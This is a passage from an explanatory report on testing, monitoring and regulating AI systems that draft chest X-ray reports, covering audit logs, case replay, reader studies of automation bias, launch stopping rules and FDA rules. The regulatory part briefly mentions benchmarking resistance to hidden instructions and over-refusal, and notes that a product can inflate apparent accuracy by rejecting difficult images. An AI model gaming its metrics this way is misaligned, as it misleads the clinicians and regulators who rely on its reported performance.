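| Prompt | The full text, with hidden instructions, the doctor's request and attached reports | Whether a wrong history could have steered the draft |
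| Versions | Exact identifiers of the model and of the software around it | Which system wrote the draft |
| Settings | Temperature, random seed, length limit, thresholds for withholding an answer | Whether chance or a threshold played a part |
| Raw output | Every word, box and score before other software processes them | Whether the software lost or changed something |
| Warnings | Failed checks, quality flags and refusals, and whether the screen showed them | Whether the radiologist had a warning |
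| Human edits | The draft as displayed, the changes and the signed report | Whether the model or the radiologist made the error |

A *checksum* is a short string that a program calculates from a file. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing a single pixel gives a completely different string, so a matching checksum shows that the archived image is the same one the model received. The program should calculate the checksum from the pixels alone. Otherwise, correcting the spelling of the patient's name in the file would change the checksum even though the X-ray is the same.

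The record also has to cover preprocessing, which is easy to forget. When the software passes only a sample of a CT scan or tissue slide to the model, the record has to show which slices or patches it selected.

Chen and colleagues found two of the other gaps in their own work. In an early run, their software recognized boxes only if the coordinates were in brackets, so it discarded up to half of GPT-5.1's boxes as unreadable. Anyone who had kept only the processed results would have blamed the model. They also recorded the exact identifier and month for each hosted model, because the supplier can change the model behind a name. They ran the two medical models themselves but did not fix the revision of either at the time. They kept the files but decline to say which published revisions they are.

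*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common format called MedLog. Each record has nine fields, including the model, the user, the patient, the inputs, the outputs and what happened afterwards. For large files such as images, it stores an identifier instead of a copy. The software opens the record before the model runs, so the log also includes failed calls. For a drafter, this lets the reviewer tell an X-ray that produced an error from one that nobody sent.

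None of MedLog's four hospital trials involved radiology, but one shows why the record should include the model's inputs. In an intensive care unit in Bern, a model predicted circulatory failure partly from laboratory results. Among patients who did deteriorate within eight hours, Noori and colleagues found that the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since the last laboratory test rose from under 2 hours to over 22. The low scores looked reassuring at the bedside, and only the stored inputs showed that the laboratory data were old.

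Existing standards cover parts of the table. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a draft guide from the main standards body for electronic health records, requires a label on any data that AI has influenced. Details such as the model version, the prompt and the person who checked the output are optional, so a hospital could follow the guide fully and later know only that some AI had been involved. IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025) gives imaging software a standard way to record whether a person or program accepted or rejected each AI result. It does not define how to make that judgement, and it has no scale for how serious a rejected error was.

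The reviewer also needs to trust that nobody has altered the record since. *AuditWeave* (2026) describes the need as seeing the evidence for one conclusion, in order, with proof that it is unchanged. Logs commonly do this by including in each entry the checksum of the entry before it, so altering an entry breaks the chain at every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain, so the hospital should regularly send the latest checksum to an outside party.

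### Replaying a case

The best test of a record is to use it. Before the hospital relies on the system, someone outside the team that runs it should pick a few dozen stored cases, including some with warnings or failed calls, and work from the record alone:

1. Retrieve the images and compare their checksums.
2. Repeat the preprocessing and compare the checksum of the result.
3. Send the rebuilt input to the same model version with the same settings, 20 times.
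4. Compare the findings in the new drafts with those in the stored raw output.

The first two steps should succeed every time, and any failure means that the record is incomplete. The later steps need more interpretation. For the patient in March, the reviewer might find any of the following:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The checksum of the archived X-ray does not match | The model received a different image, or someone has altered the file |
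| The raw output mentions a pneumothorax but the displayed draft does not | The software around the model lost it |
| All 20 new drafts omit the pneumothorax, and radiologists can see it | The model reliably misses this case |
| 12 of the 20 new drafts report it | Chance largely decided what the radiologist saw |
| Radiologists who don't know the outcome cannot see it either | The draft was justified, although it was wrong |

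Twenty runs give only a rough estimate. If the finding appears in none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper limit).

Replaying a case is also a better way to test what caused an answer than reading the model's reasoning. The reviewer can remove the old report that said "no pneumothorax" and run the case another 20 times. If most drafts now include the finding, the old report very probably caused the model to omit it.

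### What replay cannot recover

An answer often cannot be reproduced exactly. Storing the seed, the number that starts the random draw of words, makes the draw repeatable, but small rounding differences can still change the answer, even at a temperature of zero. These differences arise because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A hosted model handles requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the same request can therefore get slightly different probabilities depending on what else the server is doing. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that software settings meant to force identical results do not always work.

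*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these differences in text models and found that they hardly affected words with a probability near 0 or 1, but were significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A replay is thus most likely to differ where the original choice between words was close. The sepsis trial in MedLog shows a similar pattern in whole answers. A language model in San Diego read the same patients' notes repeatedly, and its answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average. Agreement was 98.9% on whether a patient had refused treatment, which the notes state outright, and 86.4% on signs of infection, which take interpretation.

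Engineers can remove the variation between runs if they control the server. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got identical output from a text model in 1,000 runs by making the arithmetic independent of batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) argues that most requests do not need identical output and proposes enforcing it only for uses such as safety audits. For ordinary reviews, comparing findings over 20 runs is enough.

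A retired model limits the review more severely because the reviewer may be unable to run it again. OpenAI returns a "fingerprint" that helps users notice when the system behind a model name has changed (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026), but this does not restore the old version. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026) distinguishes between recalculating results from stored responses, which remains possible, and calling an outside model again, which may give different wording. A hospital should ask the supplier to keep each version available for as long as reviews are likely, or to deposit a copy with a third party. If the supplier refuses, the reviewer loses only the repeated runs and can still compare checksums, read the prompt and the raw output, and show the X-ray to other radiologists.

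Keeping this evidence also creates privacy risks, because the prompt may contain the patient's history and the record documents how individual doctors work. Noori and colleagues recommend restricting access by role and storing references to clinical data instead of copies. References expose less data, but they work only while the archive keeps the original unchanged, so the image and the record should have the same retention period. Noori and colleagues also warn that detailed logs could help an attacker copy a model or find out whose data was used to train it, which gives manufacturers a legitimate reason to limit who sees the logs.

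Limited storage is a poor reason not to keep the exact input to a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. A greyscale image of 896 by 896 pixels takes about 0.8 megabytes uncompressed, so 30,000 X-rays a year take about 24 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. CT inputs take more space, about 2 terabytes for 30,000 scans at MedGemma 1.5's limit of 85 slices per scan, so the hospital may prefer to store the slice numbers and rebuild the input from the archive.

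To save space, Noori and colleagues suggest that hospitals could keep detailed traces, such as the model's reasoning and internal scores, for only a sample of cases once a system is running steadily. A sample is enough for spotting trends, but hospitals should keep the items in the table above for every case. If a hospital keeps them for only one case in twenty, there is a 95% chance that they will be missing for the patient who comes back with a collapsed lung.

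## Trying the system in the hospital with the clinicians who will use it

A tester can run almost every check described so far without a clinician. But the patient's doctor receives a signed report, and its accuracy depends on what the radiologist does with the draft. A hospital can test the claim that a radiologist reviews every draft.

### The model's score and the team's score

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies question whether a radiologist and a model do better together than either does alone, as might be expected if each can catch the other's errors. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) tested readers, an AI and the two combined on the same cases. Six residents and two medical students graded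 35 bedside chest X-rays three times, at least two weeks apart. They wrote free text in one session, filled in a blank form in another, and in a third corrected a form that an image classifier had already filled in. The study used kappa to measure agreement with the majority of six experts.

| Who graded the X-rays | Kappa | Mean time per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Readers, free text | 0.58 | 88 s |
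| Readers, blank form | 0.60 | 37 s |
| Readers, pre-filled form | 0.71 | 25 s |
| Classifier alone | 0.81 | – |

The readers did better with the classifier than without it, but their edits to its answers on the form lowered agreement with the experts from 0.81 to 0.71. More senior radiologists might have made better edits. Neither the classifier's score nor the readers' unaided score would have predicted this result.

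The blank template accounted for 51 of the 63 seconds saved. A hospital that compared dictation with AI-drafted templates would credit the AI with time the template saved. The comparison should therefore use the same template with and without the AI.

### Four steps, from installation to launch

| Step | Who sees the drafts | What to measure | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Testers | Share of examinations with a draft on time, drafts attached to the wrong examination, gaps in the audit record | Any draft under the wrong patient |
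| Silent trial | Graders, but not the treating clinicians | Missed and invented findings on consecutive cases, answers withheld, delays | Results below the pass mark |
| Reader study | Radiologists, on past cases | Errors caught, adopted and introduced, reading time | Drafts cause more errors than they prevent |
| Limited launch | A few radiologists, on current patients | Errors found by blind second readers, edits, reading time, later corrections | A limit fixed in advance |

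Installation checks cover the connections between systems. The draft has to appear under the right examination before the radiologist starts reading, and no software should sign it automatically. Huang and colleagues report that the model at Northwestern finished a draft in a median of three seconds. Staff should also practise switching the system off, because a launch with stopping rules depends on their being able to do so.

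The silent trial comes next. The system runs on every eligible case as it arrives, because a hand-picked sample would leave out difficult cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a cardiology paper, lists things to measure in this phase that are also useful here, including delays, missing data and how often the model is used on patients it was not built for. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British lung cancer project used its silent phase to choose settings and prepare the safety case the health service requires. Hospitals have to write much of the protocol themselves. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, cites earlier work that found no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare.

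In a silent trial, the radiologist signs the report without seeing the model's draft, so the two readings are independent. A second radiologist can then settle each disagreement without knowing which version came from the model, and reread a sample of the cases where the model and the first radiologist agreed, since both may have missed the same finding. After launch, radiologists edit the drafts, so agreement between draft and report is much weaker evidence that the draft was correct.

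A one-month silent trial at a hospital that takes 30,000 chest X-rays a year covers about 2,500 cases. If 1% show a pneumothorax, that is 25 cases, enough to expose a gross failure but too few to measure sensitivity, so rare findings still need to be tested on archived cases. A silent trial of any length also cannot show whether radiologists will notice the system's errors.

### What a wrong suggestion does to a reader

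*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, from 2023. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

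These gaps combine the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, so they overstate the harm. A fairer baseline is the same reader's performance on the same case without AI, which a University of Nottingham team used in a study published in July 2026. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers interpreted 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious regions. On the 14 cancers that the tool had missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, which means the typical reader found ten of them unaided and five or six with the tool. Eye tracking showed slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these images.

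False alarms did not cause similar harm. Specificity rose from 21% to 39% on 14 healthy cases that the tool had flagged. Readers may have taken a low suspicion score as reassurance. They may also have recalled fewer women in the second round for some other reason, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Everyone read unaided first, so the order of the sessions could account for part of both changes.

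Less experienced radiologists can be vulnerable to false alarms too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced radiologists called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced radiologists did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

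AI can still make readers more accurate overall. The Radiological Society of North America describes a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women and detected cancer more accurately with AI support. But readers can improve on average and still do worse when the AI is wrong. For a system that drafts reports, the closest equivalent to a cancer the tool misses is a finding the draft omits.

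### Trials of AI-drafted reports

*Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent text persuades a reader more than a coloured outline does, but found no study that tested this directly. Trials of drafts have mostly measured speed and average quality. The first three trials in the table used real systems, including Aidoc's First Read, whose results appear in Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). The last, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), was a pilot with simulated drafts.

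| Trial | Readers and cases | Time per case, without and with drafts | Quality, without and with drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 12 radiologists for chest and 15 for other X-rays; 11,980 X-rays in each condition | 189 s, 160 s | No difference found in a blind review of 800 reports |
| *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* | Junior radiologists; 296 patients at three hospitals | 148 s, 121 s | Mean agreement score 4.14, 4.30 |
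| First Read | Over 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays | – | Important discrepancies on chest X-rays 4.8%, 3.3%; on CT 4.4%, 2.4% |
| Acosta and colleagues | Three readers; 20 chest CT scans | 573 s, 435 s (medians) | 0.38, 0.27 important errors per report, not a significant difference |

The results consistently favour the system. The First Read result is the most striking because the reviewers did not know which reports had started as drafts. However, it is a preliminary figure from a company, and its value as evidence depends on how cases came to be read with or without the system.

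A study may find no difference because it reviewed too few reports to detect one. If the 800 reports at Northwestern were split evenly, the review had a good chance of detecting a doubling of serious errors from 5% to 10%, but it would probably have missed a rise from 5% to 7%. In the DeepSeek trial, a senior radiologist revised every report before clinical use, so the step that was scored was still followed by a second human check.

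Only Acosta and colleagues planted errors, putting one to three into half of the drafts. They found no significant increase in mistakes, but this result is based on about 15 readings of faulty drafts. They say larger studies are needed to determine whether radiologists stay vigilant. Several of them work for a company that makes radiology AI.

*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (November 2026) is one of the few studies to suggest how many errors a reviewer overlooks. One radiologist checked 100 AI-written chest X-ray reports against the images and found important errors in eight. Two weeks later, with the model's written reasoning on the screen, the same radiologist found errors in those eight and three more. If all 11 were real, the first review caught at most 73% of the faulty reports. The reasoning may have helped,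 or the radiologist may have benefited from a second look. Showing the reasoning also raised the median review time from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds, which would use up much of the half-minute that drafts saved at Northwestern.

It also matters which X-rays are read faster. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI cut the mean reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. All of the saving came from X-rays that the AI called normal, where the time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. Reading these X-rays faster is efficient when the AI is right, but they also include any with findings it missed.

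### A reader study that includes wrong drafts

A hospital's own reader study should therefore include drafts that are known to be wrong. Wrong drafts from the silent trial are better than invented ones because they show how this model actually fails. Each radiologist reads every case twice, several weeks apart, once with the draft and once with the usual template. Half of the radiologists start with the drafts.

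Each pair of readings, one with a model's suggestions and one without, has four possible results. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* reported them for radiologists diagnosing brain MRI scans. The language model in that study based its suggestions on the written findings.

| | Right with AI | Wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| Wrong without AI | 20.8% | 2.0% |

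(The table treats every harmful change as one from a right diagnosis to a wrong one.)

The AI helped more than four times as often as it hurt. A hospital should still review the errors in the top right cell separately and grade each one for harm, because the radiologists would not have made them without the AI.

The share of wrong drafts also affects the result. If half are wrong, readers soon become suspicious. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss more disease as it becomes rarer, and the same may well be true of errors in drafts. A reasonable compromise would be to use 150 X-rays, 20 of them with wrong drafts, and not tell the readers how many to expect. Twelve radiologists would produce 240 readings of wrong drafts. If they caught 80%, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, or more in practice, because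 they would all read the same 20 wrong drafts. Radiologists will probably be less vigilant in daily work than in the study.

The study can also compare ways of showing the draft. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* suggests having the reader look first without AI and record an impression. This keeps the first reading independent but reduces the time saved, and a hospital can measure both effects.

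### How many errors get through

Suppose a system drafts 10,000 reports, 2% of the drafts contain an important error, and radiologists catch 80% of those errors. They correct 160 of the 200 wrong drafts, and 40 errors reach the signed reports.

Unaided radiologists make more errors than that. *RadCLARE* cites a daily error rate of 3–5% in radiology reports, or 300 to 500 in 10,000. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), raters found a critical error in 3.0% of radiologists' reports. On these figures, drafting would prevent at least 85% of important errors.

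That is too good to believe. With First Read, the measured rate on chest X-rays was 3.3%, or 330 in 10,000, about eight times the example's 40. Reviewers may count differently, but the example also makes three generous assumptions.

The first assumption is the quality of the drafts. In the study of longitudinal reporting, 4.6% of AI-generated reports had a critical error. The second is the catch rate of 80%, which matches a test in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, where attending radiologists and residents found 80.0% of the errors planted in 200 reports. But those errors included spelling mistakes, which are easier to spot than a missing nodule, and readers in the Nottingham study found only 39% of the cancers that the AI had missed. The third is that radiologists never introduce errors into a correct draft, although readers in the Aachen study by Khoobi and colleagues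 made a pre-filled form worse on balance.

If *e* is the share of drafts with an error, *c* the share of those that radiologists catch, and *s* the share of correct drafts that they spoil, then

errors left = 10,000 × [e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s]

| Drafts with an error | Caught | Correct drafts spoiled | Errors left in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 0% | 40 |
| 2% | 40% | 0% | 120 |
| 4.6% | 80% | 0% | 92 |
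| 4.6% | 40% | 1% | 371 |
| 10% | 40% | 1% | 690 |

The result in the fourth row is close to what unaided radiologists achieve, and the result in the fifth is clearly worse. Whether review makes a drafter safe therefore depends on numbers that each hospital has to measure.

A lower total number of errors can also hide new harm. If the Nottingham figures applied to the 200 patients with a wrong draft, radiologists would miss the problem in 58 of them (29%) without the draft and in 122 (61%) with it. The drafts would cause 64 additional errors in this group, even if they prevented several hundred elsewhere. Many people would accept that trade-off, but the hospital should know about it.

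### A limited launch with stopping rules

Northwestern introduced its model in stages, by location and type of imaging, and only some radiologists could use it at first. A staged introduction limits the damage from an unexpected fault and leaves a comparison group. Radiologists who did not use the model showed no change in reporting speed over the same period, which makes it more likely that the model's draft reports caused the faster reporting among those who did.

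During the launch, a second radiologist should reread a random sample of signed reports without knowing which ones began as drafts. Suppose rereading found important discrepancies in 4% of reports before the launch. The hospital could reread 300 of the new reports and stop the launch if 20 or more contain an important discrepancy. If the true rate is still 4%, this rule stops the launch by mistake about 2% of the time. If the rate has doubled to 8%, it stops the launch about 83% of the time. Checking the running total every week would cause more false stops, so the plan should also set the number of checks in advance. Some events should stop the launch at once, such as a draft shown under the wrong patient or a signed report that names the wrong side for a procedure.

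Checking the edit log takes less work and can warn that radiologists are missing errors. If the silent trial found important errors in 5% of drafts, radiologists who catch them all should make important corrections to about 5%. If they make such corrections to only 3%, they are missing roughly two in five errors. Counting changed words is not enough. At Northwestern, edits to chest X-ray drafts amounted to a median of 31% of the draft's words, but many of those edits may have been stylistic.

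### Reporting without a radiologist

In the first row of the table, removing the radiologist would leave 200 errors instead of 40. Vara, a Berlin company, announced in September 2026 that it had received European CE certification for a product that reports some screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them. According to the press release, republished by the investor VI Partners as *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), the certificate covers only organised screening, and at least one radiologist still reads every examination that the system does not classify as clearly normal. Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt this autonomous mode immediately.

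The main published evidence comes from radiologists using the AI as support, not from the AI clearing mammograms alone. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that in PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists chose when to use the AI. Cancer detection was 17.6% higher with AI than without. The study's own paper, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, calculates that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group if nobody had read the 56.7% of examinations that the AI tagged as normal.

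This is good evidence that radiologists found few additional cancers among the examinations tagged as normal, but weaker evidence that few were there. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on untagged ones. Normal mammograms are quicker to read anyway, but if the tag also made radiologists look less closely, this automation bias would have hidden some of the cancers the AI missed.

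If no radiologist checks the AI's results, the earlier tests have to meet a higher standard, starting with the choice of measure. Imaging Technology News (2025) describes an American study of a mammography AI in which 99.8% of the women the AI classified as negative were free of cancer, compared with 99.9% for radiologists. These figures are so close only because cancer is rare in screening. The AI's sensitivity was 74.4% and the radiologists' was 88.6%, so among 10,000 women, 60 of them with cancer, the AI would miss about 15 cancers and the radiologists about seven. With a stricter threshold, the AI's sensitivity rose to 94.0%, so it would miss about four, but it flagged 41.8% of examinations for a radiologist to read.

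An automatic "normal" also closes the case without a radiologist, who might have noticed that the image was blurred or belonged to another patient. The software therefore has to meet the pass marks for withholding an answer on its own, at every site and on every machine.

Monitoring becomes harder because there is no signed human report to compare with the AI's result. Vara's safety system tracks each site's equipment, daily performance signals, cancer detection and recall rates, and returns the site to full radiologist reading when these measures move outside set limits. Equipment changes show up quickly, but a fall in detection takes longer to recognise because a site with 1,000 examinations a month expects only about six cancers, and chance alone will produce three or fewer in about one month in seven. Programmes would also need to have radiologists read a random sample of the closed examinations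 without seeing the AI's result, and to trace cancers that appear before the next screening round.

Screening mammography is a good place to start, because the images are standardized and the question is always the same. Chest X-rays are harder, because calling one normal means ruling out pneumothorax, nodules, fractures and many other findings. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study in which reviewers recorded missed findings in 18.5% of their ratings of AI-only chest X-ray reports and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports. Similar averages would not justify removing the radiologist, because the model may miss different and more dangerous findings, and it will repeat the same mistake at every hospital that uses it.

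## What regulators require before a system is sold

Before a hospital can buy a drafting tool, the manufacturer normally has to satisfy a regulator. American and European law both require evidence that a medical device is safe and works for its intended use, but few binding rules specify which tests a vision-language model needs. Most of the detail is in recommendations, and some appears only in a paper that the FDA published in August 2026 to collect opinions.

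### When a chatbot falls outside device law

Whether device law applies to a product depends on its purpose, whatever technology it uses. The FDA wrote in its August paper that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". In the United States, AI counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The FDA does not typically regulate AI for scheduling, billing or general wellness information.

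A general chatbot can read an X-ray without being a medical device, because its developer offers it for writing, programming and answering questions, and the user decides to upload the X-ray. If the developer advertised the same chatbot as a way to check for pneumonia, it would have a medical purpose. American regulators consider advertising and other evidence of intent as well as the label, so a disclaimer in small print alone does not prevent a chatbot from being a medical device.

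US law also exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, partly on the condition that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption excludes software intended to analyse medical images, so a product sold for drafting X-ray reports cannot use it.

Other cases are less clear. MedTech Dive reports that in 2024 the diabetes company Dexcom added generative AI to an over-the-counter glucose sensor to give personalized wellness advice, and said the feature needed no premarket submission. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA's August paper does not explain which generative functions are devices.

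European and British regulators also start from the maker's stated purpose. A hospital gives a general chatbot a medical purpose if it connects the chatbot to its image archive and tells radiologists to draft reports with it. Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who changes a general system's purpose so that it becomes "high-risk" takes on the legal duties of its provider.

### Three American routes to market

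Most new devices reach the US market by one of three routes. In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale. The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it can set "special controls" that apply to every later device of that type, and later manufacturers can use the first device as their predicate. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and requires the manufacturer to prove safety and effectiveness with evidence about the device itself, usually including clinical trials.

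An AI product can use a predicate that has no AI if the two have the same intended use and the AI does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A report drafter may struggle to meet this condition even if its predicate is an AI detector, since the detector might look for four findings while the drafter can mention thousands. The first drafter may therefore need the De Novo route, in which case the special controls set for it could determine what every later drafter has to test.

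The FDA has already cleared a product that includes a language model through the 510(k) route. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the product is UpDoc's software, cleared in December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares such submissions, describes it as a conversational system built around a deterministic protocol. That design may explain why a government spokesperson said in September 2026 that none of the authorized AI devices was generative. The clearance is weak evidence of how the FDA would treat a model that writes the medical findings.

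In April 2026, the FDA denied a petition to exempt some radiology AI software for detection, diagnosis and triage from parts of the 510(k) premarket review requirements. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale.

### What the FDA's draft guidance recommends

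The FDA's most detailed advice on evidence is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft issued in January 2025 and marked "Not for Implementation". Manufacturers can check the FDA's guidance database for a final version, but that would not be binding either. In FDA guidance, "should" means that the agency recommends something but does not require it.

Statutes and regulations require manufacturers to validate a design under actual or simulated conditions of use, control later design changes, and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Since February 2026, the regulation on quality systems has incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers.

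The FDA's draft guidance covers much of what the earlier tests require. It recommends that test data come from different hospitals than the training data, and suggests using at least three geographically diverse American sites. It also recommends that developers not see the test data, and that the manufacturer set the study plan and pass marks before testing starts.

The FDA also wants the lower end of the confidence interval, not just the measured result, to exceed the performance goal. If the goal is 80% sensitivity, a drafter that catches 86 of 100 pneumothoraces fails. One that catches 172 of 200 has the same measured sensitivity but passes, because the larger sample narrows the interval.

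Reader studies with and without the device usually provide the main evidence for imaging products that help a doctor decide. This design suits a system that drafts reports, although the FDA does not specifically recommend including drafts known to be wrong. The agency also recommends reporting results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, hospital and equipment. Unless the manufacturer makes a claim about a group, it needs only "reasonable numbers" of patients from that group. A manufacturer could follow this advice and still miss a serious weakness on portable X-rays.

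One recommendation addresses a problem that is easy to overlook in systems that withhold answers. A product can improve its apparent accuracy by rejecting difficult images as poor in quality. The FDA suggests a worst-case calculation in which every rejected image counts as an error. In this invented example, two products receive the same 300 X-rays with a pneumothorax:

| Product | Rejected as poor quality | Caught among the rest | Apparent sensitivity | Worst case |
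|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 190 of 200 | 95% | 63% |
| B | 15 | 256 of 285 | 90% | 85% |

Product A looks better only if the calculation excludes the images it refused to read. The worst-case calculation is too harsh if most of those images were unreadable, so the FDA also recommends examining the rejected cases.

The FDA's draft is less useful for free text. Its measures for diagnostic outputs cover yes-or-no results, risk groups and continuous scores, so a manufacturer has to work out how to apply them to a paragraph. The FDA warns that a model can learn irrelevant clues, such as the features of a particular scanner, but does not recommend swapping images to test whether an answer depends on the finding. It also warns that heatmaps and other explanations can "significantly mislead users" if nobody has validated them.

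Requirements for monitoring after sale are also weak. The FDA recommends that manufacturers watch for changes in patients, inputs and performance, but it generally requires a monitoring plan in a 510(k) submission only when special controls for that type of device call for one. According to RAPS, the American College of Radiology objected that the draft "encourages, but does not require" such monitoring and does not clearly outline mechanisms such as periodic reports or outside audits.

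### Authorizing updates in advance

A manufacturer normally needs to make a new submission to the FDA before changing a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This requirement is poorly suited to models that improve every few months. A *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) lets the FDA authorize specific updates in advance. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. If an update stays within the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without another submission.

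A plan for software that drafts reports might allow retraining on additional portable X-rays. The manufacturer could promise to release the new version only if its sensitivity for pneumothorax is reliably above 80% on portable X-rays and has not fallen by more than two percentage points on other X-rays. Such a plan would not cover adding CT scans or letting the software sign reports.

A test set becomes less informative each time developers reuse it to evaluate an update. The FDA expects test data that was not used in training, according to the law firm King & Spalding. But developers who repeatedly choose the version that scores best on the same 300 X-rays are adapting the model to those X-rays, even if they never train on them. A strong plan would therefore add new test cases for each update.

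A PCCP also works only for changes that the manufacturer can foresee. If the drafter runs on another company's foundation model and that company replaces the model without notice, the manufacturer will not have planned for or tested the change. The manufacturer would need a fixed version of the model, a contract that guarantees notice, or frequent tests that can detect an unannounced replacement.

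### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper with 26 questions about such devices. The agency states on its page for the paper that it "does not represent draft or final guidance" and does not propose policy changes. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal authority for the ideas discussed.

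The paper places each function on a grid. One axis is how independently the software acts, from giving information, to directing a person's action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how severe the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output. In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics describes them, recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department carries a lot. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice less directive.

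A report drafter is difficult to place on this grid. It only writes text for a radiologist, which suggests low independence, but a missed pneumothorax could kill a patient. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, where independence affects the probability of harm and consequences affect its severity. The comparison works only if the radiologist catches errors. Radiologists who mostly accept faulty drafts would provide little protection, so a drafter's position should depend partly on a reader study. Lenz also does not say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, as Covington notes, or how the grid relates to the existing risk classes.

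#### Benchmarks followed by clinical confirmation

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. A manufacturer would first run large non-clinical benchmark tests, then confirm the results with clinical evidence. The agency would evaluate "the final user-facing device", as RAPS quotes the paper, rather than the foundation model alone. This matters to drafters because the prompt, the image resizing and the software checks all affect what the radiologist sees.

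Innolitics lists ten areas for benchmarking. Several match tests described earlier:

- Resistance to hidden instructions and other attempts to manipulate the model, with excessive refusal also counting as a failure.
- False confidence, which the FDA would treat as a safety failure.
- Stable answers across repeated runs, rephrased questions and different input orders.
- Performance in different patient groups.

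None of the ten specifically addresses whether an answer depends on the image. This is a serious omission for radiology, because text-only models can score well on questions that supposedly require an X-ray. The comparison with doctors has the same weakness, because an examiner can reasonably assume that a doctor who answers a question about an X-ray has looked at it, but cannot assume this of a model.

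For clinical confirmation, the paper describes five methods:

1. Testing on data from past patients.
2. "Shadow deployment", another name for a silent trial.
3. Conversations with actors trained to play patients.
4. Review of real cases by clinicians.
5. A prospective study, in which researchers follow new patients.

Actors are of little use for testing a drafter, but the other methods are well suited to it. The FDA writes that confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". For outputs with no single correct answer, it suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The median standard could be too low for a finding that the median radiologist often misses. A manufacturer would also need a good sample of radiologists to establish the median.

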